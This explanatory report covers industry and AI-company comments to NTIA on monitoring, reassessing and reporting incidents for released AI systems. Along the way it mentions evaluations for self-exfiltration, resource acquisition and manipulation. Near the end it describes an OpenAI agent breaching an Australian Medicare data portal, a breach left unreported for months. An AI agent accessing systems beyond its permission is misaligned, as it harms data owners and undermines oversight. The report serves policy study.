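# What industry groups and AI companies told NTIA in 2023 about accountability after an AI system is released

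## What the US government asked in 2023, and who answered

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. On 13 April 2023 it published a request for comment, a formal public call for views, on how the developers and users of artificial intelligence should answer for what their systems do. Companies, trade associations, advocacy groups, academics and more than a thousand private individuals replied. NTIA also asked whether someone should check a system again after its release, once people are using it, and at what points in the system's life such checks are useful.

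NTIA has no power to impose duties of this kind. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre, noted in its comment that NTIA "is not a regulatory agency" and that its conclusions could only persuade. NTIA planned to use the replies to write a policy report, which it published in March 2024. The commenters were therefore writing to an adviser, hoping to influence what Congress, the White House and enforcement agencies might do later.

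NTIA explained in its request (Federal Register, 2023) why it thought the subject needed attention. Organisations were already using AI in hiring, lending, health care, housing and policing. Governments had begun to demand checks: the European Union's Digital Services Act required audits of very large online platforms, the draft EU AI Act required certain high-risk tools to pass an assessment before deployment, and New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools. But people did not agree on what "audit" or "assessment" meant, there were few standards to audit against, and some critics feared that a narrow audit would create a false sense of security. NTIA also quoted a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department body, that the data behind AI systems can change over time, "sometimes significantly and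 unexpectedly", and alter how the systems work, which would make test results from launch less reliable over time.

### Accountability as evidence plus consequences

The request uses "assurance" to mean reliable evidence, given to people outside the organisation, that an AI system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) describes accountability more broadly, as requiring those who develop or deploy AI to be able to assure others that their systems are worthy of trust "and face consequences when they are not."

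*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), the full version of NTIA's findings, draws this as a chain. Documentation, disclosures and access to the system make evaluations such as audits possible, and evaluations give regulators, courts and customers something to act on. Goodman's example of an incomplete chain is a rule requiring companies to disclose their training data and the known limits of a system. Such a rule makes nobody accountable unless someone can use the information to bring a case, enforce a regulation or choose another supplier. By the same reasoning, a company that monitors its product closely after release and keeps the results to itself may well fix faults sooner, but nobody outside the company can hold it accountable.

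In its June 2023 announcement, NTIA (2023) compared AI audits to the financial audits that make a company's accounts believable. Alan Davidson, then the agency's head, drew the same parallel in remarks that appear in the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*. NTIA conceded in its request for comment that the comparison is imperfect, because financial auditors follow relatively uniform practices and it expected AI accountability to remain a mixture of methods, at least in the near term.

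### One hiring tool, two firms

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it to decide whom to interview. The software firm is the *developer* and the supermarket chain is the *deployer*. Hiring is a *high-risk use* because a faulty score can keep someone from getting a job.

Before the sale, the developer might carry out an *impact assessment*, a documented review of what could go wrong and the steps taken to prevent it. Its staff might do *red teaming*, deliberately trying to make the tool fail or cause harm. The developer might also hire an outside body to do a *third-party audit*, an examination of the tool against stated criteria. According to the Federal Register text, "assessment" often means an internal review and "audit" an external one at a single point in time, although people use both words loosely and either can be continuous.

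One criterion for such an audit, mentioned in the request, is the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under this rule of thumb, a group's selection rate suggests possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose the tool passes 50% of men and 45% of women in its first month. The ratio is 0.90, so the tool meets the criterion. A year later, the mix of applicants has shifted, and the tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70. The software has not changed, and the original audit was correct at the time. Only *post-deployment monitoring*, which means watching how a system behaves and is used after release to find and fix problems, would reveal the drop in the ratio.

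The supermarket chain might also start using the scores to choose staff for promotion. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association, uses the term *material change* for a significant change in a system's intended purpose, as here, or in its type of input data.

The request describes the difficulty of noticing such problems in hiring tools specifically. A newly deployed, custom-built tool has no performance history. If a tool has many customers, the vendor may hold data that the employer under audit lacks, or it may have limited its own data collection to protect privacy. A proper check could therefore need data from both the supermarket chain, which sees its own applicants, and the developer, which may see a pattern across customers.

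The scoring tool might run on a third company's *foundation model*, a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. That company may not know that anyone is using its model to sift job applications. When commenters discussed *licensing*, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models, they usually had foundation model developers in mind.

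### The questions that bear on the period after release

NTIA asked 34 questions under six headings. Neither "monitoring" nor "incident" appears in any of them, so commenters who wanted to discuss either had to raise it themselves. Question 16, on the lifecycle of an AI system, came closest to these topics. The lifecycle runs from choosing a problem to solve, through design and training, to deployment and use, and the request describes many points at which someone could usefully evaluate the system. The timing of an audit affects what it can find out and for whom.

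Question 16 has four parts. NTIA first asked whether accountability measures should look only at the model and its data or also at the organisation and setting around them. It then asked at what stages audits or assessments should take place. In the third part, it asked how often they should happen, what should decide the frequency, and how an organisation could put "continuous auditing" into practice and communicate the results. Finally, it asked what wording in a law or policy would secure the right timing. The question gave commenters an obvious place to support or oppose regular rechecks of released systems.

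Five other questions affect what a duty after release would mean in practice.

| Question | What NTIA asked | What it would settle for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 15, value chain | Where between the suppliers of data and models and the final customer should accountability efforts focus, and how can they allow for unknown later uses? | Whether the software firm or the supermarket chain answers for skewed scores |
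| 17, risk | Should measures depend on the risk of the technology or of its setting, and who should calculate that risk? | Whether a tool that scores applicants needs more checking than one that sorts invoices |
| 20, records | Which records, such as logs and version histories, should developers and deployers keep, and for how long? | Whether anyone can establish which version rejected an applicant last year |
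| 28, costs | What do audits and assessments cost, and who should bear the expense? | Who pays for the second audit, and the third |
| 30, government's role | Should policy work sector by sector or across the economy, should it mandate accountability measures, and who should enforce any federal law? | Whether an employment regulator, a general AI law or nobody requires the recheck |

In question 1, NTIA also asked whether accountability practices could have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. In question 26, it asked whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier. Together, the two questions invited commenters to choose between voluntary and binding duties.

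NTIA told commenters that they did not have to answer every question, which limits what a reader can infer when a comment skips a topic. A company that wrote nothing about how long to keep logs may have objected to the idea or had no view.

### The NIST framework

Many of the comments cite the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set up responsibility and policies), map (work out the context and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). It also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy, transparency and fairness, and NTIA used that list in its inquiry.

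The framework covers systems in use. A draft that Goodman cites divides the lifecycle into seven stages, ending with one for operation and monitoring and one for use and its effects. The "manage" function includes plans for monitoring deployed systems, responding to incidents and withdrawing systems from service.

The NIST framework has no legal force, however. A US–EU roadmap that NTIA quotes describes it as "not a compliance mechanism" and as neutral about what the law should require. A commenter who endorses the framework could therefore mean either that voluntary guidance is enough or that Congress should turn the guidance into duties. To understand the commenter's position, the reader also needs to know who the commenter thinks must follow the framework and what should happen to those who do not.

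### Who answered

NTIA announced in June 2023 that it had received roughly 1,447 comments, and later counted over 1,440 unique ones. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Of the institutional comments, about 48% (roughly 84) came from industry, including trade associations, about 37% from advocacy groups and about 15% from research organisations.

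Individuals mostly wrote about other issues. Goodman reports that nearly half of them objected to generative AI companies using copyrighted works as training material without permission. Detailed proposals about audit timing or record-keeping came more from organisations, and this report focuses mainly on six industry commenters.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) is the country's largest business federation. It sells no AI, and its members include companies of every size and industry, many of which buy AI systems from other companies. In the hiring example, it would represent the supermarket chain at least as much as the software firm.

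BSA represents companies that sell software to other businesses. BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* lists cloud storage, data processing and customer-management software as examples of their products. These companies often supply software that their customers then use day to day, so the division of duties between developer and deployer affects them directly.

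Microsoft was a member of BSA and also filed its own comment. It sells cloud computing, office software and AI services. In a later letter to NIST, it called itself a "developer, deployer, and user of AI systems" (Microsoft, 2024), so a duty on developers, deployers or users would apply to it.

Google announced on 20 April 2023, a week after the request came out, that it was merging its DeepMind and Brain research teams into Google DeepMind, according to Fortune. NTIA cites the comment under Google DeepMind's name, while press reports treat it as the position of Google as a whole.

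OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sells access to the foundation models behind it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it sells access to its Claude models. Other firms build both companies' models into products, so either company could be the third company in the hiring example.

Google submitted 33 pages of comments, Microsoft 16 and OpenAI six, according to Torres in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*.

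Comments from two other industry groups help show whether the Chamber and BSA were typical. The Business Roundtable (2023) is an association of more than 200 chief executives from every sector of the US economy. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2023), has over 450 member companies, including academic publishers and suppliers of educational technology and financial information.

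### What kind of evidence the comments are

All of these documents are advocacy. They record what each organisation asked the government to do in June 2023 and what it chose to say about its own conduct. A company's comment recommending red teaming is not enough on its own to establish how much or how carefully the company practised it. Trade association comments are harder still to interpret because an association's members may disagree among themselves.

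The evidence for Microsoft and Google DeepMind is also second-hand: NTIA's citations of particular pages of their comments, and press summaries, chiefly one by Torres and one from Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. Some points hold up when checked against other sources. Both Goodman and Search Engine Journal report that Microsoft favoured licensing requirements for foundation models, and the company itself promises to support a licensing regime in Microsoft (2023), a list of voluntary commitments from that July.

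Google's comment is less clear from the sources. They agree that Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, with guidance from a central body such as NIST. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, relaying a Washington Post report, reports that a Google executive defended the plan. Only Torres mentions Google suggesting that deployers of high-risk systems should document them and undergo independent risk assessments. Torres's summary does not make clear whether Google wanted the law to require those assessments, or whether they would continue once a system was in use.

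## Which released systems should be reassessed, and how often

A rule that requires companies to recheck AI systems after release must specify which systems it covers and what triggers each new check. Industry commenters broadly agreed that riskier systems deserve more scrutiny, and Goodman endorses tiers of obligation for the same reason. But the commenters measured risk differently, so a system in one commenter's top tier could fall outside another's rules.

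### What "risk-based" meant

Goodman reports that some commenters wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect people's rights or safety, while others wanted it for the most capable models, regardless of their use.

BSA wanted Congress to regulate only high-risk uses of AI. *Impact Assessments*, a short BSA policy paper, gives software that predicts the fonts in a document as an example of a system that needs no assessment. The same technology can have both high-risk and low-risk uses. In its comment to NTIA, BSA described companies that retrain an open-source language model to recognise corporate forms or transcribe internal meetings, and argued that this is much less risky than some consumer products built on such models. BSA did not list the high-risk uses, but it cited the Colorado Privacy Act, which requires an assessment when automated profiling creates a foreseeable risk of, for example,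 unlawful discrimination or financial injury. A tool that scores job applicants would probably meet that test.

SIIA also started from intended use. It recommended building on a definition Google proposed in May 2023, which covered applications that "pose a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or of cutting off access to essential services. Agencies that know each sector would then decide which systems qualify. SIIA objected to the draft EU AI Act's list of high-risk categories because such a list includes harmless systems along with dangerous ones. Education may need extra care, for instance, but not every classroom tool is high-risk. The Business Roundtable likewise asked for standards that fit the use case and its context.

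The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote that the scope of risk "should be focused on specific harm to individuals." This focus is narrower than it may look, because harm to an individual can be detectable only by comparing groups. In the hiring example, the evidence of a problem is the ratio between two groups' pass rates. A woman rejected by a tool that was biased against her has suffered a specific harm, but her rejection alone cannot establish the bias, and she cannot see the ratio. NTIA had asked separately whether accountability measures could deal with systemic or collective harm. The Chamber answered that companies already have strong legal and reputational reasons to avoid harm, and it recommended voluntary frameworks.

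Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* proposes measuring a model's capabilities and the risks of deploying it. Evaluators would check for dangerous autonomy by testing whether a model can upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons or launch cyberattacks. They would check for manipulation by testing whether it can shift the beliefs of a varied sample of people. The company warned that rules based mainly on computing power or dataset size would cover too many models or too few.

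OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) focuses on "highly capable foundation models". OpenAI called the scale of computing its methods required a "promising basis" for placing extra expectations on companies like itself, and asked for those expectations to be scoped carefully so that others could still compete. Microsoft's support for licensing foundation models implies a similar focus.

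The hiring tool is squarely within BSA's scope, but it would almost certainly pass Anthropic's tests for weapons design and self-copying, because scoring applications doesn't require those abilities. A general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon belongs in the top tier under a capability test, but a rule based on intended use may not cover it if nobody intends that use. Anthropic's proposal leaves room to consider use as well as capability, as its own customer rules did at the time. Those rules prohibited using its models to decide financial eligibility and required further vetting for some legal and medical uses.

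### When to look again

The Chamber wanted companies to build "self-regulatory accountability mechanisms" into every stage of a system's life. It did not say how often systems should be reviewed. It called it vital to defer to different sectors on "the appropriate cadence for review", because risk varies by use and industry. It also said that "stringent compliance timelines" and overly prescriptive mechanisms can harm innovation and the competitiveness of US developers.

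There is a reasonable case for this, because a lender's credit model and a hospital's diagnostic tool go wrong at different rates, and a single national interval would be too short for some systems and too long for others. But the proposal depends on someone in each sector setting an interval. The Chamber praised financial regulators for examining firms and fixing problems before consumers are harmed, and a bank's supervisors could plausibly decide how often it should review a model. In its comment, the Chamber did not name anyone who would do this for a supermarket chain's hiring tool.

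The Chamber wrote that any laws on algorithmic bias should give a defence to companies that have tested their own systems and taken active steps to correct what they found. That could encourage companies to retest released systems without a set timetable. But unless the law also said how recent the test must be, a company might rely on results from before launch.

BSA gave the most specific answer. It asked for an impact assessment before launch and every year afterwards, with an update after any material change, such as the supermarket chain's use of hiring scores for promotions. Developers could therefore make routine changes to a system without a new assessment.

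BSA's trigger misses some changes because it depends on a system's purpose and type of input. If a hiring tool still read written applications to choose interviewees, a company could completely rewrite the scoring method and wait until the yearly review to reassess it. A shift in who applies would not trigger a reassessment either, because the applications would be the same type of data. Yet in the same answer, BSA explained that bias can arise after deployment when the people a system encounters differ materially from those in the data used to train or evaluate it.

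Anthropic wanted models evaluated during training, directly after it and before deployment, and again whenever a major training run produces a significantly more capable model. It said a model may also need a new audit without being retrained. In its example, a developer adds or removes a classifier, a component that labels content and can be used to block harmful requests, and the altered model then gets dramatically different results on a capability test.

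This covers changes that BSA's wording could miss, but nobody can know that a model's results have changed dramatically without running the test again. A trigger based on capability therefore needs some routine testing, and Anthropic specified only that evaluations should be frequent enough to detect meaningful changes. The trigger also wouldn't help with the hiring tool in its second year, when the applicants had changed but the software was the same.

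OpenAI wrote that assessments should "consider how systems might evolve over time" and build this into the process, but it gave no timetable or event that would require a reassessment. It described its own safety work as continuing throughout deployment, and it used automated evaluations to compare versions of its models.

SIIA said it was critical for all AI systems to follow best practice for testing and evaluation across the lifecycle, but it considered self-assessment and greater transparency enough for most. For high-risk systems, it would let sector agencies choose the measures, presumably including how often to repeat them. The Business Roundtable said that technology-specific standards "can quickly become outdated". A system could then pass a yearly review against criteria that no longer suit it.

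### What reassessment would cost for the hiring tool

Suppose the software firm assesses its hiring tool before launch and then updates it every month for two years. Twenty-three of the 24 updates are routine, such as bug fixes and small adjustments to the scoring. But in the eighth month, the firm updates the tool to score recorded video interviews as well as written applications. This update is a material change because video is a new type of input data.

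Under BSA's rule, the firm carries out four assessments: one before launch, one at the end of each year and one for the video update. A hypothetical rule requiring an assessment for every update would raise the total to 25, so the material-change condition saves the firm a lot of work.

The cost estimates for the two rules use $200,000 per assessment, the low end of the "hundreds of thousands of dollars" that the Chamber said audits and assessments can cost. The Chamber gave no source for that figure. The last column of the table uses $200,000 for the first assessment and $50,000 for each later one, because staff can reuse much of the earlier work.

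| When the firm must assess | Assessments in two years | Cost at $200,000 each | Cost if repeats are $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch only | 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Before launch, yearly and on material change | 4 | $800,000 | $350,000 |
| Before launch and on every update | 25 | $5,000,000 | $1,400,000 |

At the flat price, assessing every update costs $4.2 million more than BSA's rule. Few small firms could pay that, and some would probably update less often, which could leave known faults unfixed for longer. The flat price supports the Chamber's warning about strict timelines, at least for a rule this demanding. It is weaker evidence against yearly review, which alone adds $200,000 a year.

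The Chamber also argued that the deployer or user ultimately pays, because vendors pass their costs on to clients. It worried most about start-ups and small businesses, which might merge with other companies or stay out of the market. A vendor with 50 customers could recover $800,000 by charging each one $16,000, while a start-up with two customers would need to charge each $400,000. BSA wanted deployers to carry out assessments too, so the supermarket chain would have its own costs on top of its share of the vendor's.

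The Chamber's figure covers both audits and assessments, while BSA proposed only internal assessments. BSA argued that many companies already do privacy impact assessments under state and EU law and can adapt those processes for AI. According to BSA's policy paper, at least ten US state privacy laws require assessments for certain kinds of data processing.

That is a good reason to doubt that every assessment would cost $200,000, but adapting a privacy assessment would save only part of the work. A privacy assessment under EU law describes how an organisation processes personal data, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates for people and how the organisation will reduce them. A company could reuse the forms, staff and approval process, but it would still have to test whether the hiring tool scores men and women differently. Companies that no privacy law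 requires to do assessments, which may well include small start-ups, would have less to adapt. BSA did not estimate the cost of an adapted assessment, so we cannot tell from the two associations' comments how much yearly review would cost.

### What testing before release can miss

The strongest support for reassessment in NTIA's report comes from outside industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that companies cannot rely only on checks before deployment, since these can miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. Goodman gives several reasons why checks might miss this. Some risks cannot be identified in advance. A company that builds on someone else's model may fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and make it safer or more dangerous. People also use systems in ways the developer never intended.

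Goodman cites the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a similar view. ARC, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, had been working with Anthropic since November 2022 to assess whether the company's models could spread and acquire resources on their own. ARC told NTIA that it is "insufficient" to test a system only under the terms of its intended deployment. Goodman reads this as a point about risks that change with actual use. In its next sentence, which the report quotes in another note, ARC asks for full red teaming, with access to fine-tuning and other specialised tools. A developer could run all of these harder tests before release, so ARC's comment supports continuing checks less directly than the Center for Democracy & Technology's does.

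The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *AIPGWG Jun 2023 Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), written by academics, also calls for "iterative accountability mechanisms" throughout the development and deployment lifecycle, for both specialised and general-purpose systems.

BSA's yearly review would catch some problems that a launch test misses, but it could catch them late. In the hiring example, women's pass rate fell from 45% to 35% over a year while men's stayed at 50%. If the fall was steady, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's dropped below the four-fifths mark after about six months, about six months before the yearly review. If 1,000 women applied each month, about 2,250 of the 6,000 who applied in that second half-year would pass, about 450 fewer than at the original rate. A check every three months would find the problem by the ninth month.

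The yearly review would also need to include fresh results. BSA's list of what developers should document includes a summary of how they evaluated the system "prior to sale" but doesn't mention later tests. Deployers would summarise how the system is evaluated "if applicable". A developer could therefore complete its list every year by describing the same pre-sale test. The review would then find the falling pass rate only if the supermarket chain had been tracking its own results between assessments.

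NTIA itself recommended independent evaluation of some high-risk models and systems both before release and "on an ongoing basis", but did not specify how often.

### The 10^26 threshold after three years

Anthropic was the only one of these commenters to give a number for a technical trigger. It suggested that, until better capability tests existed, a training run of at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations) could be grounds for review. It called model size and computing power "imperfect proxies for capability." Anthropic also suggested using the same figure to decide which training runs developers should register with their government before starting them.

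In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence against its own threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that had advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figures include training after the first, general stage. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

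A regulator relying on the 10^26 trigger alone would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, including some of the models it most needed to review. This supports Anthropic's 2023 caveat without discrediting the rest of its proposal, which also called for review before deployment and after a significant change in capability. It counts more against OpenAI's suggestion that computing scale could identify the companies with extra duties, although OpenAI had tied that suggestion to its "current engineering approach".

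Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and warned that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, a tenth of the earlier figure. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might cover more of Anthropic's models than most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

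The lower figure will go out of date in the same way. If training methods become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations can produce a model that once needed 10^26, and further improvement will bring capable models below that figure too. Kaplan discusses an alternative called pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to compress text in its first stage of training. It can help forecast a model's strength, but Kaplan identifies three drawbacks to using it to set a limit. A model could also learn to write code and solve scientific problems in a later stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

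## Who should monitor a system in use, and what should be recorded and reported

BSA said the deployer (the supermarket chain in the hiring example) should track a system's results between yearly reviews. Other commenters wanted the developer to keep more of the responsibility.

### BSA's case for leaving monitoring to deployers

BSA argued that the deployer should monitor for problems in use and keep a feedback channel for people to report them. Its reason was that a developer cannot see how its customers really use a system and does not deal with consumers itself. It said the developer should give the deployer the information it needs for its own impact assessment, such as the system's capabilities, known limitations and guidelines for intended use.

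BSA's *AI Developers and Deployers*, a short policy paper, gives the example of software that helps a bank sort loan applications. The developer knows the data it used to train the software and how certain features work. But the bank deals with applicants and decides who gets a loan, so it is better placed to judge whether its lending is fair and to add safeguards. BSA compares this division of roles to privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how and why to use personal data from companies that process it for them.

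The argument fits hiring well in one respect. Goodman quotes a report, submitted by the Institute for Workplace Equality, that recommends adjusting a hiring algorithm once the employer has hired enough applicants to provide new data. Only the supermarket chain knows how its new hires turned out, but the software firm would probably have to make the adjustment, so it would need the chain to share that information.

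### What a developer can see when it hosts the model

BSA's claim that developers cannot see actual use is too broad. OpenAI, for example, told NTIA that it detects misuse of its models with human reviewers and automated systems, including classifiers that look for content likely to break its rules. OpenAI may warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly ask for such content. It also updates its rules as it learns how people use its models.

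ChatGPT by itself is consistent with BSA's position, which accepted that a company can be both developer and deployer. But OpenAI also applies its usage policies to companies that build products on its models. When one of these products sends a request to a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI has at least a technical opportunity to examine it. Microsoft, a BSA member, had earlier told NIST that AI is run "as a service rather than as a fixed product", and recommended evaluating its impact throughout deployment.

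Still, misuse is easier to detect than harm from ordinary use. A classifier that flags hateful content would miss the problem with the hiring tool, because each application and score would look normal and the fault would appear only in the pass rates. A company hosting the tool might not know the applicants' sex or whom the supermarket chain interviewed, and its contracts or privacy law might prevent it from using the data to find out.

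Where the data is available, though, a developer with many customers can find problems that no single customer could. For example, a small employer might use a hiring tool to screen 40 men and 40 women in a month. If 20 men and 14 women pass, the women's pass rate is 70% of the men's. With so few applicants, a tool that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap of six or more by chance in about one month in five. Fifty employers with the same results would together have 2,000 applicants of each sex, with 1,000 men and 700 women passing, and chance could not plausibly explain that gap.

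This is a good reason to give hosting developers some monitoring duties, but not to relieve deployers of theirs. Pooled figures can hide one employer's bad results among the good results of 49 others, and the employer, not the developer, hears from rejected applicants.

### Open-source models

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, cannot monitor the model's use in this way, because anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers. BSA wanted open-source developers' duties, including testing, risk assessment and documentation, to end at release, with later duties falling on whoever puts the model to use. It said that requiring open-source developers to monitor or interact with downstream users "would generally not be workable".

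That is a convincing objection to compulsory monitoring, but a weaker reason to end every duty at release. A developer can accept fault reports, publish warnings or release a corrected version without knowing who its users are. Goodman gives the example of an AI image generator, whose developer would need to learn about later adaptations and harmful incidents to deal with deepfakes at scale. These duties would only partly reduce the harm, because a corrected version would not remove the copies already in circulation.

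BSA's rule also assumes that the deployer is able and willing to carry out the duties. A supermarket chain running an open-source model could keep a feedback channel, but someone using such a model at home to make fake intimate images of a neighbour will not, and BSA's division would not require anyone else to look for this misuse.

### Dividing responsibility between companies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce favored more protection for deployers than BSA did. It said developers should not be able to "completely shift the burden of accountability to deployers" who use a system as intended and instructed. In the hiring example, the software firm would keep some responsibility as long as the supermarket chain used the scores to choose interviewees. The chain would lose that protection if it ignored the instructions and used the scores for promotions.

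Although the Chamber generally favoured voluntary measures, it wrote that developers "should be required" to give deployers instructions detailed enough to let them test for bias, reduce foreseeable risks, train staff, arrange human oversight and "ensure continued compliance". The deployer would then do much of the checking after release. The Chamber also wanted NTIA to bring companies together to write non-binding templates for contracts that share the work fairly. These templates would not oblige a large vendor to offer such terms, and a small employer may not be able to negotiate them.

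Anthropic focused on who should be liable when a system causes harm. It argued that a developer cannot predict or control every use of a general-purpose model, and that making developers solely liable could hinder progress. It said companies that build commercial products on a model should expect some liability for their own uses, and that deployers and end users also have a duty of care. Anthropic suggested dividing liability according to how much each party had customised the system, how that party vetted customers and users, and the system's end use.

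If the supermarket chain retrained the tool on its own staff records, the chain would take on more of the liability. Dividing liability this way gives each company a reason to monitor the part it controls. But it is a poor substitute for an explicit duty to monitor, because a court usually divides liability after someone has been harmed, and a rejected applicant who cannot see the pass rates may never sue.

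Microsoft also proposed a role for the companies that run data centres. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reports that Microsoft wanted AI controlling critical infrastructure, such as electrical grids, to run only in licensed data centres and have "safety brakes" that return control to people. The Northlines, an Indian newspaper, reported that Microsoft's later proposals for India included safety and security monitoring after deployment in such centres. Operators of high-risk systems that control infrastructure would also have to test and monitor them. These proposals come from Microsoft's wider policy papers and would not cover a hiring tool.

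In its reply to the comments, NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable and should share information with each other. Goodman explains that developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers should report back on "refinements and actual impacts" so that developers can adjust their systems. Without such reports, developers may make inaccurate claims about their products. BSA asked deployers to collect feedback but did not ask them to pass it to the developer. With the hiring tool, the supermarket chain could then know about a fault without telling the software firm, which might be the only one able to fix it.

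### What each company would keep on file

BSA proposed separate records for developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The Chamber gave one list, mainly for generative AI, of records that organisations might need for internal review.

| Record | BSA: developer | BSA: deployer | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Known limitations | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
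| High risks and steps to reduce them | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Training data | Overview | Not listed | Data sources |
| Evaluation | Summary of evaluation before sale | Summary, if applicable | Not listed |
| Notices to people affected | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Monitoring after deployment | Not listed | Yes, if applicable | Not listed |
| Changes to the model over time | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
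| Inputs and outputs | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The Chamber's records would be more useful than BSA's for investigating a particular case. If a woman asks why the tool rejected her last year, an investigator needs to know which version was running, what it read and what score it gave. BSA's records describe the system and its risks, but its lists require none of these details. However, the Chamber expected companies to treat much of the information as proprietary and not use it for "reporting requirements", so the applicant might never benefit from it.

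The Chamber also warned that keeping data exposes companies to liability under data protection law, and that a duty to retain records could conflict with a duty to delete them. This conflict is real for individual applications but much smaller for monitoring, because the supermarket chain can calculate the ratio from monthly totals of how many men and women applied and how many of each passed. It could delete the applications, keep these four totals, and still detect a falling pass rate, but it could not explain an individual rejection.

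BSA said companies should keep their records for a "reasonable time period" given the system's intended use. The Chamber did not specify a period. Goodman recommends keeping documentation while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. She cites the law firm DLA Piper, which suggested three more years, and a group of music organisations, which suggested at least seven.

Torres reports that Microsoft's comment proposed a public registry of high-risk AI systems. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper that NTIA cites on the subject, proposed the registry to give non-specialists an overview of a deployed system and of the steps taken to protect people's rights and safety. Anthropic's registry of training runs, by contrast, would be confidential. An applicant could learn from Microsoft's registry that the supermarket chain scores applications with AI, but not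 that the tool had begun to fail, unless companies also had to update their entries with test results.

According to Goodman, Google DeepMind favoured structured summaries of models and their data, with more technical detail for regulators and other expert reviewers where appropriate. Neither Torres nor Search Engine Journal mentions a Google proposal on monitoring or incident reports.

### Reporting incidents

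Of the six main commenters, Anthropic came closest to proposing a system for reporting what goes wrong. It asked industry and government to design a framework for "identifying, investigating, and disclosing significant safety incidents or findings in a timely manner." It did not define a significant incident, set a deadline, name who should receive the reports or say whether reporting should be compulsory. It also wanted a way for employees to report serious safety violations to a government authority after trying the company's internal procedures. Finally, it wanted industry groups to collaborate on monitoring and disclosing harmful uses such as disinformation.

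The other comments contain less about reporting incidents. BSA endorsed detailed plans for responding to incidents, but such plans need not involve telling anyone outside the company. Neither OpenAI nor the Chamber proposed incident reports. Five weeks after the comment period closed, Microsoft promised to take part in an approved exchange of information about "critical safety and security threats to highly capable models". That would help companies learn from one another, but such threats are a narrower category than harm caused by any AI system.

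NTIA went further than any of them by suggesting that the federal government might keep a registry of adverse AI incidents. Goodman argues that such a database should include incidents that caused no harm, and that deployers might need incentives or legal requirements to contribute. By that standard, the hiring tool's falling ratio would have been worth reporting before anyone could prove that a particular woman had lost a job because of the tool.

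State laws have since answered some of the questions Anthropic left open, but only for the largest developers of advanced models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws place the duty on developers, whereas BSA had wanted deployers to deal with problems in use. Neither law is aimed at deployers such as a supermarket chain whose hiring tool has become biased.

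A breach in Australia shows the risk of letting a company decide when to tell those affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

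The delay was at least 63 days, from 30 June to 1 September, which is more than four times California's limit and 21 times New York's. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI if it discovered the breach late, but a late discovery would suggest that its monitoring had failed.

The two state laws might not have helped Australia much. A breach with minor direct effects may not count as a critical incident, and a company reporting under either law would report to US state officials. To protect organisations in Australia's position, a rule would also have to require the company to notify the owner of any system its AI breaches.

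## Whether the duties should be voluntary, and who should check them

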